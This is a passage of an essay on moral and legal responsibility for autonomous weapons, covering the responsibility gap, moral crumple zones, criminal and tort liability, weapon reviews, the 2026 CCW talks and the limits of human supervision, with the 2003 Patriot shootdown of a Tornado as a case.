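One reply to Sparrow is that nobody has to deploy an unpredictable weapon, so a commander who does so is to blame for that choice. A commander who cannot tell whether a robot will shoot prisoners should not send it where people may surrender. On this view, the less predictable the weapon is, the more the commander is to blame for sending it, even if, as Sparrow argues, the commander is less to blame for any particular killing.

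The reply works well when the commander knew the risk was high, but less well when the risk was low, as when the well-tested depot robot kills the mechanic because a sensor fails. A defender can accept that the commander does not deserve punishment and say that the death was an accident, like many others in war. Sparrow would answer that when a machine selects a person and fires at them, the death is not an accident in the way it would be if a shell were blown off course. Much of the disagreement is about whether a machine's selection is a decision, for which someone must answer, or a malfunction in a tool.

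The reply also shifts blame away from the supervisor. If the wrong was sending the robot, the blame belongs to the commander who sent it or the official who approved the weapon. The soldier at the console may have had no say in either decision.

### Too many people to hold responsible

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the trouble with AI is that a great many people are responsible for the harm it does, not that nobody is. The article sets out the theory of strict moral answerability, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues later applied to AI agents. Under this theory, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

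Kiener takes the test case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Nobody should punish the driver, but it would be appalling for the driver to shrug and call it bad luck. The parents are entitled to an account of what happened and what precautions the driver took, and perhaps to an apology. Kiener then replaces the driver with software. Engineers wrote the code, a quality team tested it for rare situations, compliance officers checked it against the standards, designers decided how many alerts the user would see, and the user chose how closely to watch. Each of them had a duty to prevent such deaths and may have contributed to this one.

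The same list for the depot robot would include the officials who set the trials and the commander who chose the strip of ground. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke makes a related argument against Sparrow, that armies can settle who is responsible within the chain of command. This helps because armies already record who gave which order. It helps less with a contractor's engineers, who are usually outside that chain.

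Kiener presents this theory as the best explanation of cases like the lorry driver's but does not claim to prove it, and other philosophers reject it. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that a driver who made no error of judgment has nothing to answer for. Even if Kiener is right that someone owes the family an explanation, this does not refute Sparrow, who is looking for someone a court could justly convict.

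It is also unclear whether the theory covers the supervisor. A supervisor has a duty to guard against wrongful shots, but one who had no time to intervene may not have caused the shot.

### Blame for the nearest person

In practice, the public usually blames someone. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied who took the blame after well-known accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology's reputation.

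At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps, and turned a minor fault into a partial meltdown. A maintenance worker had left other valves closed two days earlier, and no indicator showed this. Managers had known for weeks that a filter was clogging but kept the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it "primarily on human error".

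Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers watching it fly. One of them pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The pilots had a little over four minutes to recover. Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on that aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

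Elish's idea differs from the responsibility gap because it describes how people assign blame, not who deserves it. In a crumple zone, the operator is blamed, while designers, managers and regulators with as much control or more get little attention. A gap can lead to a crumple zone, because when nobody clearly deserves the blame, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the controls. Elish also distinguishes the crumple zone from ordinary scapegoating, because the way the system works sets the operator up to take the blame. For example, regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set time to take over, so a failed handover can officially count only as the pilot's failure.

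The human operator does not always get the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the harm came to light slowly, so investigators had traced the fault before the public heard of it, and because the technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong. A wrongful shot by an armed robot is more likely to be sudden and public, and the supervisor will have been watching a screen that seemed to show what was happening.

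Elish agrees that the operators in these cases made real mistakes and that automation has made flying much safer overall. Her complaint is that the operators' share of the blame was out of proportion to their control. The cases are a handful of civilian accidents chosen to illustrate an idea, and they concern public opinion, mostly in the United States. They do not show how often operators are blamed this way or how a court-martial would rule. The usual military comparison is with the Patriot missile crews whose batteries shot down allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

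### What the person is there to do

Part of the unfairness begins before any accident, when an institution puts a person in the system without deciding why. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that a regulator might want such a person to fill. These include correcting errors, keeping things running when the machine fails, slowing decisions down, justifying them, protecting the dignity of the people affected, and being accountable, though some people are there only as a "warm body".

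These roles can conflict. A supervisor who is meant to slow a missile defence system down cannot also help it react in time. A supervisor who corrects errors needs training, information and the power to act, but anyone with a rank can be named as the person accountable. An army that doesn't specify the role can staff and equip the post for the least demanding one, then judge the supervisor by the standards of the most demanding.

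Crootof and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that an algorithm does something badly and that people do it well, so they add a person. They overlook the new problems that the combination creates, such as a handover in the last few seconds. The three lawyers disagree about how far to trust algorithms, but they agree that the law should regulate the person and machine as one system. At the depot, that would mean testing whether a tired soldier at the end of a shift can recognise a surrender on that screen and stop that gun, instead of only requiring a soldier to be there.

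### An experiment on feeling responsible

In *Don't blame me*, published in February 2026, Faas, Uth and colleagues tested whether people still feel responsible when software narrows their choices. They recruited 280 people online and kept the data of 274. Participants did not need any experience with drones. Each watched ten short videos of an autonomous delivery drone that got into trouble, for instance in bad weather. When the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

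A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, it left participants six, four, two or one to choose from. In the first nine rounds it always left the correct action available. In the last round every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience a failure. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

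Participants with one option felt much less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. Effect sizes calculated from the reported statistics indicate that the number of options accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in how responsible participants felt, but only about 4 per cent of the variation in how responsible they thought the AI was. The small effect on ratings of the AI may be why the summary reports no change in them, although the results section gives a statistically significant one. Ratings of the developer did not change significantly.

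Restricting people to one option also made them faster and more accurate, but cutting six options to two did not improve their accuracy. In this task, the design that improved performance also left people feeling least responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might respond by offering "pseudo-choices", which keep people feeling responsible without giving them any real influence.

The result supports the critics' claim that people connect responsibility with choice, but it applies only partly to weapons. The participants were amateurs in a simulation where nobody could die. The study also measured how responsible they felt, whereas the crumple zone is about blame from others, and a supervisor who feels blameless may still face a court-martial.

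The choices in the experiment also differ from the supervisor's choice at the depot. Participants with one option could reject it, but this could not save the drone, and across all the groups people rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. At the depot, holding fire does save the mechanic, so the supervisor has a real alternative if there is time to use it. A Phalanx crew with a missile approaching is closer to the single-option group, because refusing to fire may mean losing the ship. It is reasonable to expect that crew to feel less responsible for a mistaken shot, but the experiment did not test anyone in that position.

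### What a criminal court would have to prove

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets a demanding standard for convicting anyone of a war crime. Under Article 30, unless another rule applies, the accused must have acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or been aware that it would happen in the ordinary course of events, and knowing that it might happen is generally not enough.

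Suppose the depot robot shoots a man who has raised his hands. If the supervisor saw him and let the gun fire because they wanted him dead, a prosecutor could at least argue that there was intent, but would still have to show that doing nothing counted as committing the crime. If the supervisor froze, looked at the wrong camera or trusted the robot, there was no intent. A commander might be guilty if they knew that the robot always fires on people who surrender and sent it where some were bound to do so, but probably not if they knew only that it sometimes makes mistakes.

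Under Article 28, military commanders also answer for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if they knew or "should have known" about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that this doctrine of command responsibility fits robots badly. The doctrine makes a commander liable for a subordinate's crime, and a robot cannot commit a crime because it has no guilty mind. The commander also cannot punish a robot, and may be unable to stop it if it acts too fast or the radio link fails.

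The commander may also lack the knowledge required for liability. Human Rights Watch asks whether learning of one robot's unlawful attack puts a commander on notice about that robot alone or about every robot with the same software. Until a commander is on notice, a robot could repeat unlawful attacks without anyone being criminally liable, whereas a court could at least convict a human soldier who fired. One failure should count as notice about every robot with identical software, but an army that updates the software after each incident could argue that the warning concerned an earlier version.

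This reasoning relies on a standard under which commanders are not liable for negligently failing to find things out. Many lawyers read "should have known" in Article 28 as a stricter standard for military commanders. That reading would make a commander's knowledge easier to prove, but it would not make a robot's act a crime.

Human Rights Watch excludes weapons whose operator can effectively review and veto each strike, because it does not regard them as fully autonomous. Its argument therefore applies to a supervised weapon only if the supervision fails in practice, for example because the supervisor has too little time. A defender of supervised weapons can accept the whole legal analysis and treat it as a reason to make supervision effective.

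Defenders can also point to offences other than war crimes. Under US military law, a supervisor who neglects to watch the screen can be guilty of dereliction of duty without having wanted anyone to die. This closes part of the legal gap but makes a crumple zone more likely. Neglect is easiest to prove against the person at the console, whose shift, orders and keystrokes are on record. It is much harder to prove against an official who accepted inadequate trials two years earlier, and a civilian engineer is usually not subject to military law.

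### Payment without guilt

Victims could also seek compensation without proving a crime. Human Rights Watch thinks they would rarely win in the United States, where the law largely protects the armed forces and their contractors from suits over combat. Even without that immunity, a plaintiff would have to prove a defect in complex software. A civilian's death would not be enough to prove one, because the law of war allows some incidental civilian deaths.

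Rebecca Crootof proposed a different remedy in *War Torts* (2016). Crootof and colleagues later summarised the article as concluding that autonomous weapons will inevitably make mistakes, with horrific consequences. Domestic law separates crimes, for which the state punishes a guilty person, from torts, for which a wrongdoer pays the victim. Crootof would apply the same distinction to the law of war. A war crime would still require a guilty individual, while a war tort would be a serious violation of the law of war for which the state is responsible, even if no individual acted intentionally or recklessly.

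Making the state pay compensation regardless of what the supervisor was thinking answers the critics' complaint better than an override does. The state would have less need to find the supervisor guilty, and the payment would come from the government that chose the weapon and could have funded better testing. In civilian law, *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024) proposes a similar shift of liability from the people in the loop to those outside it.

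Human Rights Watch had already considered a related idea, a no-fault fund like those that compensate people injured by vaccines, and rejected it as a substitute for accountability. It doubted that many governments would agree to one, and argued that compensation does not condemn a wrong or deter future ones as punishment would. The first of these objections to compensation also applies to war torts, although a finding that a state broke the law condemns the wrong more strongly than a payment from a fund does. The deterrence objection is weaker, because punishing a supervisor who could not have prevented the shot will not prevent the next one, whereas a defence ministry facing a large bill might withdraw or repair the weapon.

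War torts would still leave some victims without compensation. A no-fault fund pays anyone who proves harm, but a war tort requires a violation of the law of war, and the United States holds that a malfunction alone is not a violation. If it kept to that position, the family of the mechanic killed by a failed sensor would have no claim.

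## Who should have the last word: national command or outside reviewers

If the supervisor controls very little of what an armed robot does, the most important decisions come earlier, when officials choose whether to buy the weapon and where to use it. Outside reviewers could object then. Suppose a panel of engineers and lawyers from outside the army finds that the depot robot cannot recognise surrender and refuses to approve it. If the defence minister still wants it at the fence by the end of the month, either the minister or the panel must be able to overrule the other.

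### Why commanders should be able to overrule reviewers

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, supports the minister's side. It attributes public trust in the US armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from elections through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out the mission. An outside reviewer with a veto would break that chain, because the reviewer is unelected and no commander can give them orders.

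Suppose the panel keeps the robot out of the depot, and raiders kill three soldiers guarding it instead. The minister, who wanted the robot, has to explain those deaths to parliament and the families. Voters can remove the minister at the next election but not the panel. Critics of supervised weapons complain that the supervisor takes the blame without having control, and a minister whom reviewers can overrule would be in much the same position.

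The minister may also know things the panel does not, such as an enemy's plan for a raid, learned from an intercepted message, or which frequencies the enemy can jam. A government could share such secrets with reviewers, but each extra person who knows them increases the risk of a leak.

The Congressional Research Service reports that US officials have said they may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if competitors do. According to the White House memorandum, "undue bureaucracy" slowed American adoption of AI while competitors fielded their own systems with little regard for human oversight. Delay can also lead to civilian deaths. According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less harm to bystanders. If that is true of a particular weapon, a reviewer who wrongly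 rejects it also causes deaths, though nobody is likely to trace them to the review.

The need for speed is a much stronger argument against outside review of an attack than against outside review of a weapon. A ship's captain with a missile approaching has no time to consult a panel, but the panel would examine the depot robot months before anyone used it. Software updates make this distinction less clear. Both sides in Ukraine have changed their drones within weeks to get round the other's jamming, and a panel that took six months over each update would leave soldiers with equipment that no longer worked. That is a good reason for fast reviews and temporary emergency approvals, but a weak one for letting the minister ignore a finished review.

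People outside the administration accept much of this reasoning. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum in separate essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, writes that experts from both parties have long argued for a human chain of command in which commanders are responsible for how their forces use AI. But he adds that such a system works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks, and he doubts that many people trust this White House to do so. The government wants to use AI for anything lawful, but Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, points out that the memorandum doesn't settle whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits.

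The White House's definition of the chain of command raises this question because it covers authority exercised "to accomplish a lawful objective". A minister uses that authority when overruling the panel about a military need, but overruling its finding that the robot will shoot prisoners also means deciding a point of law in the minister's own favour.

### What the US Constitution gives the president

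Lawyers who defend presidential control start from Article II of the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief. They usually also cite two Supreme Court decisions.

*United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation* (1936) arose after Congress allowed President Roosevelt to ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war. Prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had given away too much of its lawmaking power, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Sutherland called the president the "sole organ of the federal government in the field of international relations" and stressed that presidents have confidential sources and often need secrecy, especially in wartime.

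*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned Thomas Egan, a labourer at a nuclear submarine base who lost his job when the Navy refused him a security clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal agency that hears civil servants' complaints. The Supreme Court held that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures but could not review the refusal itself. The Court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about what someone might do, which an "outside nonexpert body" could not sensibly review. The president's authority to control secret information comes mainly from the Constitution, so it does not depend on a statute.

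*Egan* was only about security clearances, but its reasoning extends naturally to predictions about how a weapon will behave in battle. The decision also means that an outside panel needs the executive's permission to see secret test results, so the officials whose weapon is under review largely control who can review it.

Both decisions are narrower than the usual quotations suggest. In *Curtiss-Wright*, Roosevelt was using a power Congress had given him, so Sutherland did not need such sweeping language to decide the case. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court ruled for the president on another question but declined to read *Curtiss-Wright* as granting unlimited power over foreign affairs. In *Egan*, the Court said that courts are reluctant to intrude on military matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

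Justice Robert Jackson set out the limit on presidential power in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he said would cut off the supply of weapons. The Court ruled against him, and later courts have treated Jackson's concurring opinion as the leading guide on the question. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. When Congress has said nothing, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where authority may depend on events. When the president acts against the will of Congress, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb", and the president can rely only on powers that Congress cannot take away.

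Suppose the depot is American and a Pentagon review has rejected the robot. If a statute lets the president waive the review, the president can do so and send the robot to the fence. If no statute mentions reviews, the president can probably send it there as commander in chief. But if a statute forbids the army to use any robot that fails the review, the president would have to argue that only the commander in chief can choose weapons in wartime. That would be hard to argue, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and make rules for them. Jackson thought these rules might reach "even command functions", though he did not say how far.

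The constitutional argument therefore counts mostly against reviewers whom Congress has not empowered. It also gives little help against treaties, because the US president makes them with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Elected leaders exercise national authority when they agree to limit their weapons. The better democratic objection is that treaties also bind leaders whom voters have not yet elected.

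### Why a government should not judge its own weapons

In the Second World War, the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for designing and testing the Mark 14 torpedo and for handling complaints about it. Submarine crews soon reported that the torpedoes passed under ships or hit them without exploding, and the bureau blamed the crews' aim. In June 1942, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine fire torpedoes through a fishing net off Australia. The holes showed that the torpedoes were running about eleven feet too deep. The Navy did not fix the last of the torpedo's major faults until late 1943.

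The bureau had a strong reason to want a working torpedo, since the faults were helping Japanese ships escape, but it still defended its design. A robot that sometimes kills foreign civilians does less harm to its own side than a faulty torpedo does, so its makers may be slower to look for the fault. The soldier at the controls would be the nearest person to blame, as the torpedo crews were.

Defenders of national command could point out that Lockwood was himself a commander and that the Navy eventually corrected its own mistake. So the story is better evidence for separating the reviewer from the builder than for taking review away from the government altogether.

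One argument for going further is that a government answers to its own voters, but its robots may hurt foreigners. The mechanic at the depot may be one, and people who live near a battlefield cannot vote against the minister who sent the robot. Even at home, voters can punish a bad decision only if they know about it, and the secrecy that keeps test results from reviewers also keeps them from voters. The privacy group EPIC made a related complaint about the June memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights while speeding up the use of AI.

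War also makes it easier to approve an armed robot. When soldiers are dying, an official who delays the robot faces immediate pressure, while the people it might wrongly shoot are still hypothetical. Commanders will most want to overrule a review at roughly the time when they are least detached in judging the weapon.

The most prominent outside critics are Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the law of war. Both want a treaty. Human Rights Watch argues for one partly because of the gap in criminal law that it described in *Mind the Gap*. The ICRC is more concerned with control over the fighting itself. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026 that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026).

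A treaty would also answer the argument about rivals, at least in principle. If each government buys riskier weapons because it fears that the other will, both may be safer if neither does. But compliance would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count. Inspectors can't tell by looking at a gun whether it will wait for a person's approval tomorrow, because its crew may be able to change that with a setting, so a government that kept to the treaty would have trouble knowing whether its rival did. The critics can fairly say that the law of war already bans many things that no one can verify in advance, such as killing prisoners, and that governments still think those bans worth having.

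### The review that international law already requires

Most states already have a legal duty to review new weapons. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances".

Each state carries out its own review. In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence carry it out. Sweden uses a standing delegation that also includes medical and technical experts, but the government appoints it. A state that buys a weapon must reach its own decision even if the seller's government has already approved it, though a small country may depend on the manufacturer for test data. Few states are known to have a regular review procedure.

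Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol, including Russia, China and Britain. The United States, Israel, India, Turkey and Iran have not joined. The Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974, three years before the protocol existed, but under its own policy. Some lawyers argue that every state must review its weapons anyway, because a state cannot obey the law of war without knowing what its weapons do. The United States does not accept that it has a specific duty to review its weapons.

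Article 36 requires states to make a determination but not to publish it, and it gives neither other states nor the ICRC a right to see the review. Publishing a useful review of the depot robot would show an enemy how to get past the fence, because the review would list what the robot's sensors miss. But a government could publish its procedure, its legal reasoning or the number of weapons it has rejected without revealing those gaps. Britain has described its procedure publicly but does not release its reviews.

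Even an honest review is narrower than many people expect. The drafters understood Article 36 to cover a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. A weapon that would be unlawful in a crowded town may be lawful in the desert, and reviewers usually approve such a weapon with conditions. The lawyers might approve the depot robot for a fenced strip with no civilians and forbid its use in streets. They would not have to ask whether anyone could fairly be held responsible for its mistakes.

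A software update to a robot's target recognition can change what the robot shoots at, whereas a rifle stays much the same for decades. Article 36 contains no test for when an update makes a weapon new, so the state that wants the update decides whether to repeat the review.

### Ban some weapons and regulate the rest

The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries that want a general ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Far more support a binding treaty of some kind. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 during the Geneva conference in November 2026, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Part of the difference is that many governments prefer a compromise treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others.

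The ICRC published a detailed version in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that attack people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal but could attack only things that are military by nature, such as a tank or a missile, and only for a limited time in a limited area. Armies would generally have to keep them away from civilians, and a person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

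Under these rules, a ship could keep its Phalanx, which shoots at missiles over the sea while a supervisor watches. The Harpy would be harder to keep. Its targets, military radars, are acceptable, but it can circle for hours with nobody able to call off an attack, so a treaty might require a shorter flight or a working radio link. The depot robot would be illegal because it selects and fires on people, no matter how good its sensors or how careful its supervisor. An army could still put the same camera and gun at the fence if a soldier had to approve each shot.

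A ban on robots attacking people is relatively clear, and it does not depend on a government's own estimate of how often its robot makes mistakes. But it rules out even a robot that is better than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier at telling a raider from a mechanic. Supporters of the ban have to argue either that no such robot is likely to exist, which may stop being true as the technology improves, or that a machine should not select a person to kill no matter how well it does the job.

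Meaningful human control is the principle behind both levels. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the review provision, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. The group later explained that such control requires predictable technology, accurate information for the user, the ability to intervene in time, and a person who can be held accountable. Whether a weapon meets this standard depends as much on how people use it as on how it works. A rested supervisor may have meaningful control over one robot but lose it when the army adds twenty more to the screen.

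The United States has preferred the term "human judgment", for the reasons it gave in 2018. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase seems to accommodate both sides, since "judgement" is the American term, "control" is the campaigners' and "context-appropriate" recalls the Pentagon's "appropriate levels". It is no more precise than Directive 3000.09, but if a treaty included it, other governments could at least accuse a state of violating it.

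### What governments decided in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework treaty with five protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This let them draft the contents before agreeing whether the result would be a treaty.

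The Netherlands chaired the group and produced a series of drafts. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the current draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate, 66 of them members of the convention. On 4 September 2026, Le Poidevin (2026) reported that US and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt, but the experts adopted their final report that day.

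Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations on a new protocol in 2027. Their proposal did not specify any bans or restrictions, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026).

The convention's review conference opened on 16 November and ran past its deadline into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the central sentence changed. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account of who wanted what is partisan, but the successive drafts make the direction of the changes clear.

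| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The members adopted the last version of the mandate and gave themselves two years. Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expects the talks to work out which weapons the law of war can forbid and which ones states can regulate instead, so the two-level compromise is still on the agenda even though the mandate omits the words "prohibitions and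 restrictions".

Most accounts name Russia and the United States as the main opponents of binding rules. Løvold reports that both weakened earlier drafts, but that Russia made the final objections. Its chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says the two countries want fewer limits on developing such weapons. It also quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling the decision to hold more talks a "significant achievement", though she accepted that one could also take a more pessimistic view. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

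The word "instrument" probably matters more than the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate", which campaigners emphasized. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee, at Russia's own suggestion, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 that work produced a binding treaty. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, whereas an "instrument" can be either a treaty or a list of good practices that no state has to follow.

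### How a state could escape a treaty

Even if the talks produce a protocol in 2028 banning autonomous weapons that attack people, a government that wanted to keep its sentry robots would still have several ways to avoid the ban.

Any of the convention's 128 members could use the consensus rule to stop the protocol, weaken it or turn it into a non-binding document. Consensus is useful because rules accepted by the main military powers are more likely to affect the weapons that matter. But it also lets the states with the most to lose from outside review decide how much review there will be.

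If the protocol passed anyway, the government could decline to join. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it, and a state needs to accept only two to belong to the convention. The government could therefore stay in the convention and keep its power to block later decisions without giving up any of its robots.

A less conspicuous route is to join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of part of a treaty for the state making it. The convention does not prohibit reservations. The United States made one in 2009 when it accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons, which restricts their use against military targets among civilians. It reserved the right to use them against such targets when it judges that they would cause fewer casualties than other weapons. A government could make a similar reservation about autonomous weapons, arguing that they are more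 accurate. It would then be a member of the treaty but still decide for itself when the main rule applied. The drafters could prevent this by banning reservations, as the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines does, though some governments might then refuse to join.

Finally, a state can withdraw from the convention or one of its protocols. Withdrawal takes effect after a year, but if the state is then at war, it remains bound until the war ends. A government that expects a war can still leave before it starts. The mine treaty has a similar rule with six months' notice. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Ukraine, which could not leave because it was already at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, and several other members objected that the treaty does not allow this.

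Some campaigners now want to leave the convention's talks. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. The mine treaty began that way, after governments that wanted a ban gave up on consensus and wrote the treaty themselves. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter than one agreed through the convention, and might come sooner. But Russia, China and the United States never joined the mine treaty and are unlikely to join this one. It would mainly bind countries already willing to accept outside limits, although it might also make it harder for the others to sell such weapons or use them alongside allies.

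The five withdrawals from the mine treaty may partly reassure defenders of national command, since a withdrawal clause lets later voters change their minds. Critics can point out that those countries had to give every other member formal notice and reasons and then wait six months, whereas a defence ministry that overrules its own Article 36 lawyers does not have to tell any other state.

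## Can a supervisor stop a wrongful attack in time?

When governments have the final say over their own weapons, the supervisor may be the only protection for someone a machine has wrongly selected as a target. To stop the attack, the supervisor must look at it before it happens, recognise the mistake and override the machine in time. The chance of stopping a wrongful attack is therefore the chances of these three steps multiplied together, which is usually smaller than any one of them.

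### Twenty tracks in forty seconds

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe a real weapon. A ship's radar picks up 20 tracks (objects it is following) that will all arrive within 40 seconds. The ship's defences will fire on every one unless the supervisor objects. Nineteen are missiles and one is a friendly aircraft. Checking a track takes 10 seconds, so the supervisor can check four. If nothing on the screen singles out the aircraft, the chance that it is among those four is 4 in 20, or 0.2. Suppose the supervisor recognises a mistake 70 per cent of the time when looking straight at it, and then stops the attack in time in 90 per cent of cases. The chance of saving the aircraft is

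0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.126,

or about one in eight. A supervisor who never misread a track or fumbled a button would raise it only to 0.2, because 16 tracks would still go unchecked. With four tracks instead of 20, the ordinary supervisor could check them all and would save the aircraft 63 per cent of the time.

The navy could instead require approval for each shot. The aircraft would then be much safer, since the ship would fire on it only if the supervisor checked it and missed the mistake, a chance of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. But the supervisor could still check only four tracks. The ship would not fire on the other 16, and at least 15 of those would be real missiles.

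Navies therefore have a good reason to use automatic modes against large missile attacks, and Directive 3000.09 exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review for the same reason. But few people climb the fuel depot's fence on any one night, so the robot's supervisor could usually check each of them if the robot waits long enough before it fires.

The example also wrongly treats the three chances as independent. A supervisor who hurries will check more tracks but recognise fewer mistakes.

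### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is the US Army's main defence against missiles and aircraft. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that it has a semi-automatic mode with a human in the loop and an automatic mode with a human on the loop. Its designers took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a US system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where a computer can mistake many more things for a missile, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began to rely on it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each engagement by hand.

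Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, says the aircraft's identification transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. The transponder had probably lost power without setting off a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Most of its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. As the Tornado began to descend, its path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them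 and fired.

The British inquiry found that the crew had "about one minute" to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. Still, the difference matters because a crew could ask a neighbouring battery in a minute but not in ten seconds. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed.

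In the British account, the crew launched the missile rather than merely failing to stop it, so a rule requiring a person to approve each shot would not have saved the Tornado.

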